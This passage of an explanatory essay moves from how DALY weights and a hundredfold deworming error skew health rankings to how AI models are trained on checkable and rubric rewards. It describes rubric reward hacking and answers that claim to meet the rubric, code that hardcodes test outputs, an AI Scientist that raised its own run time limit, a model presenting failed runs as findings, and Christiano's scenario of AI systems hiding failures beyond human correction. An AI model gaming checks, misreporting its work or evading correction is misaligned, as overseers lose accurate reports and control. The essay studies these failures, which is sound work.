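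The choice of weights has changed published totals too. *The economic impact of sight loss and blindness in the UK* estimates that sight loss caused 219,106 DALYs in Britain in 2013 using the 2004 weights, but 81,033 using the 2010 weights. At the study's value of £88,825 per DALY, the loss of wellbeing falls from £19.5 billion to about £7.2 billion.

### Age, time and length of life

The original DALY included two other controversial choices. Murray discounted future years by 3 percent a year, which reduces the 45 years lost by someone who dies at 40 to about 25. He also gave more weight to young adulthood, because children and old people depend on adults. With the usual constants, a year of life counted as 1.52 at age 25, 0.68 at age 5 and 0.71 at age 70.

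Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, rejected both practices. The global study dropped them in its 2010 edition, but Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that analysts who compare programmes still often discount health. Since 2021 WHO has recommended showing results both with and without discounting. Discounting matters most for children. Without it, an infant who dies instead of living to 80 loses 80 DALYs, 1.8 times as many as the person who dies at 40. At a 3 percent discount rate, the infant loses about 30, only 1.2 times as many.

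Counting the years lost to a death also requires an assumption about how long the person would otherwise have lived. At each age, the global study uses the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country, so a death at 40 counts the same in Sierra Leone as in Japan. Analysts comparing programmes within one country often use local life expectancy, which makes a death count for less where people die younger. But the global standard favours preventing deaths over preventing disability. If a 40-year-old in a poor country can expect to live 30 more years, their death still counts as about 45 lost years, while blindness starting at that age lasts only 30.

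Disability weights create another problem when a programme saves the life of someone who is already disabled. Suppose a treatment saves a blind 40-year-old who will stay blind and live to 85. If blindness has a weight of 0.6, the treatment averts 18 DALYs, compared with 45 for a sighted person. If the weight is 0.187, it averts about 37. A higher weight therefore makes preventing blindness look more worthwhile, but makes saving blind people's lives look less so. A funder could avoid this by counting every life saved equally, regardless of disability, but this would depart from the DALY formula.

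Anand and Hanson's other objections are harder to fix by adjusting the formula. They argue that measuring the burden of disease and allocating money require different information, and that it is inequitable only to minimise total DALYs. Suppose $100,000 would avert 1,000 DALYs in a capital city or 900 in remote villages, where people are poorer and die younger. A funder who only minimises the total will choose the city. Turner and colleagues describe newer methods that show who gains and let decision-makers give extra weight to people who are worse off. These methods address much of the objection, but only if funders use them, and a list of programmes by cost per DALY doesn't show who gains.

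### The hundredfold error of 2011

Rankings can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report funded by the Gates Foundation, put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY. At that cost, deworming ranked second in cost-effectiveness among global health programmes, after promoting hygiene. An article in *The Lancet* and several charity advisers, including GiveWell, cited the figure.

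GiveWell doubted the number and corresponded with six scholars for months before obtaining the spreadsheet behind it. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports five errors that together overstated deworming's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 100. The corrected figure was $326.43.

Nearly all the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, mental impairment due to roundworm. Three of the errors exaggerated it:

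| Error | Exaggeration |
|---|---|
| Counting every child at risk as affected, when about 5% were | 20 times |
| Applying the number of cases among a million children to about 209,000 | 5 times |
| Using a weight of 0.463 instead of 0.024, because an official table had swapped two weights | 19 times |

Together these errors exaggerated the benefit from reducing this symptom more than 1,800-fold. The error in the total was smaller because the calculation included other symptoms. A quick comparison with the official estimate would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet implied that this one symptom caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American schoolchildren, while the official estimate for all roundworm symptoms in that group was 31,000.

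The chapter had 18 authors, many of them leading experts on worms, but their reputation did not remove the need for someone to check the spreadsheet. GiveWell also made mistakes while correcting it. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY.

This was the only estimate in the report that GiveWell had enough information to examine in depth, and it chose this one partly because the number looked odd, so we can't tell how common such errors were. But errors are especially likely to affect the top of a ranking, because a mistake that makes a programme look 100 times cheaper can move it there, where donors will notice it. The opposite mistake may cause donors to ignore a good programme.

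In the same investigation, changing a disability weight reversed a ranking. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, estimated that treating schistosomiasis cost $28 to $70 per DALY and treating intestinal worms cost about $83. He gave schistosomiasis a weight of 0.02 to 0.05, but the report had used 0.005 to 0.006. With the report's weights, Sinick's calculation gives a cost of $235 to $282 per DALY for schistosomiasis, which moves it from first place to second.

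### What a health unit leaves out

Even a correct DALY figure covers only health. In the trial of glasses for tea pickers, which Kremer used to value one of USAID's grants, the glasses made workers 22 percent more productive. The 2013 study gives this kind of blurred near vision a weight of 0.011, so giving glasses to 100 workers averts about one DALY a year. If each worker earns $1,000 a year and is paid by output, the glasses also raise their combined earnings by $22,000 a year. A ranking by DALYs leaves out this gain, so a funder who relied on the ranking alone could reject an excellent programme whose main benefit isn't to health.

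Schooling and much of what people mean by dignity are missing for the same reason. The 2013 weight for being unable to have a first child is 0.008, although in some places a woman can lose her marriage and her standing in the community if she has no children.

Institutions are even harder to include. In *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) argue that health funding follows what the standard measures can count. They cite studies from Mozambique in which fast-growing HIV programmes took scarce health workers away from primary care. This harmed mothers and children, but the programmes' indicators didn't show it. An analyst could include such harm in a DALY calculation, but would have to look for it outside the programme.

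Abdi and colleagues also complain that DALYs don't capture mental illness and chronic pain cleanly. The disability weights give little support to this, since severe depression is weighted at 0.658 and the worst back pain at no less than 0.372, both far above blindness. Abdi and colleagues themselves credit disease-burden figures with drawing attention to mental illness, which death statistics had largely missed. Their complaint is more convincing for poverty and insecure housing, which cause illness but have no disability weight.

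### Moral weights and wellbeing years

GiveWell now compares charities using moral weights, which are explicit exchange rates between different kinds of benefit. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell has valued preventing a young child's death from malaria at a little over 100 units, drawing partly on a survey of poor households in Kenya and Ghana.

This lets it compare health programmes with cash. The case for deworming rested mainly on adult incomes, so a 2013 post on GiveWell's blog argued that the natural comparison was with giving people money, and that deworming was no longer clearly the better option by that comparison.

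The exchange rates can have uncomfortable implications. Doubling someone's consumption takes a little over seven successive rises of 10 percent, so raising 1,000 people's consumption by 10 percent for a year is worth about 138 units. That is more than the value of saving a child's life if it counts as 110 units, but less if it counts as 150.

Including more benefits also means making more assumptions. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2025) points out that GiveWell counts the extra income people may earn because they were protected from malaria, and assumes this gain lasts as long as the one from deworming. The institute estimates, with low confidence, that correcting this assumption would make bed nets 3.4 to 10.2 percent less cost-effective. A group of its other corrections would lower the cost-effectiveness estimate by 29 percent, which is fairly small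 compared with the threefold fall in the weight for blindness.

The institute itself prefers to measure how satisfied people are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. One wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point improvement for one person for one year. In principle this covers income, loneliness and dignity as well as health, as far as they affect satisfaction. But people can adapt to serious losses, so a satisfaction survey might also give some disabilities a low weight. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that paraplegics suffer greatly at first and often less later.

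Comparing programmes that improve lives with those that extend them also requires choosing the level of satisfaction above which life has positive value. Suppose $10,000 can either prevent the deaths of two children, who will each live another 60 years at a satisfaction level of 5, or pay for therapy that raises 200 depressed people's satisfaction by one point for two years. The therapy is worth 400 WELLBYs. Saving the children is worth 600 if life has positive value at any level above 0, but only 360 if it has positive value only above 2, so the choice of level determines which programme ranks first. Surveys of life satisfaction don't by themselves show which level is correct.

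### Trade-offs that nobody writes down

A health minister who dislikes all these units still has to divide a budget. Turner and colleagues defend DALYs by arguing that avoiding them doesn't get rid of the trade-offs. Suppose the minister can prevent a death at 40 for $10,000 or a case of blindness for $2,500, and spends everything on preventing deaths. The minister has then treated a death as at least four times as bad as a case of blindness, perhaps without thinking about it.

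That judgement is much easier to challenge if someone has written it down. Because the competing weights were in print, Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues (2017) could ask in *Does blindness count?* whether being blind is 17 percent or 60 percent as bad as being dead.

This is a good reason to publish the weights, but it doesn't justify ranking programmes by only one set. A funder could recalculate the ranking using several plausible weights, with and without discounting, and see which programmes stay near the top. In the example of one death and three cases of blindness, the order changes when the weight for blindness passes one-third. The funder would then know that the decision depends on that judgement, and could ask people who are blind what they think.

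## How AI is trained on checkable answers and how far its skill spreads

AI developers have a version of the health minister's problem, because they need a way to score success before they can train a model to achieve it. They have relied heavily on scores that a computer can calculate on its own. If models became good only at the tasks these scores cover, AI would be strong in mathematics and weak in policy advice. Whether that happens depends on how far skill spreads from the training tasks to other work.

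A language model writes text one piece at a time, and billions of internal numbers determine how likely each next piece is. Developers first adjust these numbers so that the model predicts human writing well. They then often use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A reward is called verifiable when it comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer, a software test or a proof checker.

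### Eight attempts at one problem

A common method has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

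The third step produces a number called the advantage, for which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives this formula:

Advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

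| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) explains, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92 percent of the time. At a success rate of 25 percent, it will fail all eight about 10 percent of the time, so the method works best on problems the model can already sometimes solve.

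Every part of an answer gets the same advantage. If the program checks only the final result, training reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a sound argument.

### Why mathematics and code suit this method

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields with automatic checks. In these fields, a computer can usually judge an attempt quickly, and the model can start again from the same point as often as the developer likes. The checks aren't perfect, though. If a test runs a program on three inputs, a model can pass by writing a program that just returns the three expected results.

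Suppose a model writes eight plans for making a customs office less corrupt. To reward the better plans, the developer would need eight similar customs offices, several years and a reliable measure of corruption. Even then, chance differences between the offices, like the head starts in Deaton and Cartwright's equation, could easily outweigh the differences in the plans' effects. This would also cover only one problem, and a training run typically uses thousands.

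The developer could instead set exam questions about customs reform, which have known answers. Simple rules often can't mark the answers, because correct prose can take many forms. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that rule-based checks were surprisingly narrow even in structured fields. The researchers used a model to compare each answer with a reference answer, and a small model trained this way outperformed one about ten times its size. This method makes it possible to train models in many more subjects, but a model that knows what textbooks recommend about corruption may still give a government bad advice.

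### Grading against a list of criteria

Many useful questions have no single correct answer, so developers also use rubric rewards, in which a second model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. A strong model wrote a rubric of seven to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. The model in training, the fairly small Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them.

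In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. The next table applies the study's weights to an invented rubric for a parent's question about a newborn with a fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: says to get medical help at once | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Important: explains why fever is dangerous at this age | 0.7 | No | Yes |
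| Optional: describes how to take a temperature | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Pitfall: avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The short answer could save the baby's life, but it scores no higher than a long one without the essential advice. The study got better results on the whole when the judge read the rubric and then gave a single overall score. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, this improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

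A further experiment on HealthBench compared training methods to find where the gains came from. A model trained on a judge's general impression scored 23.9 percent. The score rose to 31.7 percent when the judge had a reference answer, and to 32 percent when it had a rubric that a model had written without one. Rubrics that drew on reference answers did best, at 35.9 percent, slightly ahead of rubrics by human experts.

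GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so part of the 31 percent gain could reflect that model's grading biases. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have definite answers.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training improved a model's answers or only the scores a judge gave them. They trained a small model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, then had three leading models grade the answers with the same rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini, many of the gains were false. Among the medical criteria that it newly marked as met, the share that all three graders rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

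The stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but without them it preferred the answers the model gave before training on 78.4 percent.

| Quality, without the rubric | Change after training, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
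| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. DFID's nutrition figures had a similar weakness, because they counted a child as "reached" after one deworming tablet.

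*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

Judge's score = true quality + judge's biases + random error

Training can raise the score through either of the first two terms. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent measure of quality rises at first, then declines while the rubric score keeps improving. The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example of such a trick. The model's answers increasingly included statements that they met the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the question asked for. When the answers were regraded with instructions not to reward such statements alone, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

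Mahmoud and colleagues used fairly small models, with other models as the better judges. Their results are good evidence that the problem exists but don't show how common it is in the systems leading developers sell.

### From mathematics to conversation

A model may also get better at tasks that its training never rewarded. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies got maths problems with automatically checked answers, while others got open-ended requests with answers scored by a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer.

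| Training | Maths | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The conversation score is how often a judge model preferred the answer to a rival's, adjusted for length. Training on maths with automatically checked answers improved code as much as open-ended training did, but improved conversation a little under half as much. More checkable questions didn't close this gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored only 30.3 percent in conversation.

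The judge and the reward model may both give higher scores to long, neatly formatted answers. That probably explains only part of the gap, because the gap remained in a second test of conversation that controlled for length and formatting.

Other studies find that skill spreads unevenly even among checkable fields. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on maths helped with code, database queries and general reasoning, but training on those did little for maths or made it worse. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 coding tasks improved a model's results on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The evidence suggests the model learned how to finish work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

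Skill learned from rubrics can also spread to questions with definite answers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained a model with rubrics based on about 100,000 technical documents. The model improved on four maths and science benchmarks that didn't come from those documents.

### AI's record in four fields

These experiments make it doubtful that AI can excel only where a computer can check the outcome. The 2026 results in different fields allow a more direct test of this.

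Mathematics fits the idea well. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped solve long-open problems. But checkable fields aren't all equally easy. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record on the research group Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the group's software index.

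Forecasts can also be checked, but only once the outcome is known. A developer can train on past questions, provided the model hasn't already been trained on the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

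*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with outstanding forecasting records, but relies on extrapolating from predictions they made in 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, after arguing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results suggest the same thing.

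Persuasion is a harder case for the idea, because no automatic check can tell whether an argument would change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI raised them by about 21 pence.

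The researchers used general-purpose models with written instructions and didn't train them on the results of such conversations. The models may still have learned some persuasion from human writing, which is full of it, and from developers rewarding answers that people like. Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

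AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An adviser who wins over a minister in one meeting may likewise have little effect left by the next budget.

The shortfall is clearest in professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their organisation, Epoch AI, and graded the work by the standards they set for employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it tested.

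In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these two newer models, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, also fell short of the employee standard. This fits the idea that judgement improves more slowly than checkable skills. But the test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), all from one employer. Hong and colleagues had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, so the remaining tasks understate how much of the work AI can do.

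### Work that nobody can score

Some tasks that researchers can check in a test may be impractical for a developer to check during training. Training needs a check that is fast and cheap enough to repeat many thousands of times. Researchers can spend months on a test and pay people to judge the results, because they may need to run it only once.

| Field | Cheap automatic check for training? | Workable test? | Result in 2026 |
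|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Nearly full marks on a very hard benchmark |
| Forecasting | Yes, for past events | Yes, after a wait | About level with professionals |
| Persuasion | No | Yes, with human participants | Ahead of champion debaters and canvassers |
| Research office work | For some tasks | Yes, with expert graders | Below the employee standard |
| Reforming a ministry | No | Hardly | Unknown |

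AI's skill at persuasion refutes the strict claim that AI excels only where a computer can check outcomes. The weaker claim that AI tends to do better where developers can easily check outcomes is still plausible, and it fits Epoch AI's results and the gap in conversation that Yin and colleagues found. But two fields are too few to show how strong the tendency is, and tasks that are hard to check may also be harder for other reasons, such as how much background knowledge they require.

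The last row of the table is a problem for any version of the claim. Suppose an AI system and a retired minister recommend different reforms for the same customs office. The government can follow only one plan, and ten years later nobody will know what the other would have achieved. Experts could mark both plans for factual errors and obvious omissions, but beyond that their marks would mainly show which plan they prefer. No test score would therefore show whether the AI system's advice was better or worse than the minister's.

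## What the aid record predicts for such AI

Nobody can easily test whether an AI system gives a minister good advice on reform, but a campaign manager can find out within days whether the system wins votes. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that this difference could eventually cause people to lose control over their future.

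### Christiano's argument

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is different, because there is no quick result to learn from. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, breaks the argument into steps, which come to roughly this:

1. People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure.
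2. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best.
3. Companies and governments will give AI systems proxies for what they want, and will let these systems make more and more decisions.
4. The proxies will eventually come apart from the real goals, and by then people won't be able to take control back.

A police force might tell its AI systems to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The systems would prevent crime at first, but later they might do better on these goals by discouraging complaints and hiding the force's failures. Christiano expects people to keep getting richer for a while, so even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

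The fourth step goes far beyond anything that happened in aid. DFID could change its indicators at will, and sometimes did. Clarke suggests several reasons AI might be harder to correct. A police chief who gives up a flawed prediction tool may see reported crime rise and lose their job. Executives who profit from the systems can lobby against new rules, and a society may come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

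### Ngo's objections and Christiano's replies

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that measurable goals were the real danger. A police AI that hid crime from victims and survey researchers would need to reason about people roughly as well as humans do. Ngo thought a system that capable could also learn to follow a vague instruction, so its makers wouldn't have to give it a crude target like reported crime. He also thought institutions were under only weak pressure to pursue measurable goals, pointing out that politicians ignore most of economists' advice on raising GDP.

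Christiano replied that he hadn't meant narrow or unintelligent systems. An AI system may understand exactly what it is doing, but its developers still select it by trial and error, keeping whatever scores well. A system trained to follow instructions might learn to do either what people want or what they will rate highly. Both earn the same reward until the system finds a way to fool its raters. Ngo then said he no longer fully endorsed this part of his criticism.

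Ngo and Christiano's remaining disagreement was largely about two kinds of measurement. Training needs feedback that is quick and easy enough to give an enormous number of times. People deciding whether to keep using a system can use much slower and more laborious checks, such as a study lasting several years. Ngo expected these checks to stay reliable, because a system that had never trained on them would have had no practice at gaming them. Christiano thought developers would find ways to train for the slower checks too, for example by collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He still put the chance that AI would learn the intended goal, if people really tried, between a quarter and three-quarters.

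The aid record gives Ngo some support. The microcredit trials were informative partly because lenders had spent years improving their repayment rates rather than their trial results. But the record also suggests how an expensive check can lose its value. After an expert panel endorsed two teaching methods that had done well in trials, far more project documents mentioned them, and an official can add a mention with almost no effort.

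Christiano's first example of the gap contrasted persuading someone with helping them find out what is true. AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters, even though it had no easy automatic check to train on. Christiano's second step doesn't explain this success. But the experiments didn't test whether AI was equally good at helping people find out what is true.

### Which causes carry over from aid

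Neither Christiano nor Clarke discusses aid. Clarke looks for precedents in climate change, the agricultural revolution and the British colonisation of New Zealand. Applying the aid record to AI is therefore an inference, and its soundness depends on whether the same causes operate in both.

Of the causes of measurability bias in aid, incentives carry over best to AI. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, an officer who gets a bonus for handing out nets stops helping the ministry, because the officer doesn't care which task gets done. Many real aid workers do care, which limits the damage. Training an AI strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, and a model has nothing like professional pride to counter this unless earlier training happened to produce it.

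Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders don't trust their judgement, and AI developers now face suspicious governments and a worried public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs. It gives figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

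Such figures may leave out the best evidence. The evaluation group METR got unusual access to Anthropic to write its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so it would have been hard to turn into a simple indicator even if Anthropic had published it.

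The argument about careers is weaker. A machine learning researcher can probably publish a better benchmark score sooner than an answer to a vague question about how AI will affect government. But young development economists had a similar incentive to run trials, and trials were still only a small part of what most of them published. So we can't infer from the incentive alone how many researchers will choose measurable work.

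### Where AI differs

Some of the checks used to train AI are exact. If a proof checker accepts a proof, there is almost no doubt that the conclusion follows, whereas a funder still can't be sure whether deworming raised incomes in Busia. Developers therefore have a better excuse for favouring mathematics than donors had for favouring deworming, although a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving.

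Training a model on maths problems can also improve its conversation, though less than training on open-ended requests does, whereas a dollar spent on bed nets can't be spent again on a ministry. If training often carries over like this, favouring checkable tasks will do less harm in AI than in aid. Developers still have to divide their staff and computing power, so some competition for resources remains.

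AI can also make new measurements affordable. A ministry that could never pay people to read 100,000 complaints about customs officers could have a model sort them by office and type of bribe. The count might reveal a problem that no one had measured. But if the ministry then rewarded offices for having fewer complaints, the offices could make it harder to complain.

The last difference, that AI training tries far more strategies than an aid agency does, makes AI more vulnerable to bad measures. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 gets full marks without doing the work. An agency that tries ten strategies has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A training process that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find it, and will then make the model more likely to use it again. An agency's staff may also reject such a trick as obviously dishonest, while an automatic check will reward it every time.

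### Five predictions

With these differences in mind, the aid record suggests five predictions.

| Prediction | Basis in aid | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to checkable problems | Trials took a growing share of development research, though not clearly of aid budgets | Developers put a steady or growing share of effort into work that is hard to check |
| Proxies replace goals | DFID counted a child as "reached" after one deworming tablet | Independent measures of quality keep rising along with training scores |
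| Bottlenecks move to steps that are hard to measure | The American military built Afghan schools that often had no teachers | Final results grow as fast as the measured steps |
| Measurement spreads into new fields | The State Department's indicators grew from 400 to 1,100 | Developers and governments rely more on expert judgement and drop weak indicators |
| Safety research lags where it is hard to check | Five education projects built schools but not a capable ministry | Outside experts find that hard-to-check safety work is improving as fast as the rest |

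### Effort and checkable problems

There are signs of the first shift, but no good accounts of how developers spend their money. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) studied figures that OpenAI had published about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He concluded that, apart from one larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Those later stages include reinforcement learning, and automatic checks are an important source of its rewards.

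Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which complicates the prediction. Pretraining also has an automatic check, because the training program can compare the model's guess with the next word in the text. But the text covers almost every subject, including corrupt customs offices, so better pretraining doesn't favour mathematics in the same way. Anthropic's figures on computing power could help test the prediction if they separated work with automatic checks from work without them.

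Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that those using AI reported a tilt towards safer questions. Safe questions aren't always easy to measure, though, and scientists' own impressions are weak evidence of what a whole field studies. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* points to features of science that suit AI agents, including huge databases and work that researchers already do in code. If scientists choose projects partly for these features, fields that depend on interviews or long observation could lose attention even when their questions matter more.

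### Proxies that replace goals

The evidence for the second prediction is much stronger. Training with rubrics has produced medical answers that scored higher while becoming less accurate, and a similar problem has appeared in AI systems that do research. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that could edit the code of its own experiments. Its developers had set a time limit on each run, and in one case the system changed the limit instead of making its experiment faster.

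Such behaviour can spread beyond a single task. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. It doesn't say how much they contributed.

People often notice when a proxy fails badly, so proxies are most likely to replace goals where failure looks like success to anyone who doesn't investigate. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer work out the best possible diet for him, and he rejected an early answer that included 500 gallons of vinegar. Two false claims among twenty true ones in a long medical answer are much harder to spot, as was the failure of a nutrition programme that reported reaching millions of children.

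Better checks can limit the damage, as the stronger judge did in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. This prediction would look wrong if independent measures of quality began to rise as fast as training scores across many kinds of work.

### From writing code to shipping it

The best evidence on bottlenecks comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

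| Type of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In other words, coding activity measured by commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI's output and human work are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. For a single stage of production with equal weights on both inputs, that gives:

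Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output does too. Raising code to 2.8 while human work stays the same raises output by only 24 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26 percent. If code rose to 2.8 and people also did 50 percent more reviewing and testing, output would rise by about 80 percent.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software either. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

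Researchers seem to face a similar bottleneck. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Scientists also spend substantial time checking what AI produces. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

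A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI raises the number of new ideas from 12 a month to 40. The backlog will grow much faster, but the laboratory can choose the best ten of the 40 if its researchers can tell which ideas are promising.

These results support only part of the prediction. Work did pile up at later steps, but anyone can count releases, and a laboratory experiment is itself a measurement. Those steps are slow mainly because they need people, equipment or time. In Afghanistan, too, anyone could have counted the missing teachers. A better prediction is that bottlenecks move to whatever AI can't yet do quickly, whether because it isn't measured or for some other reason.

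### A number for limiting AI

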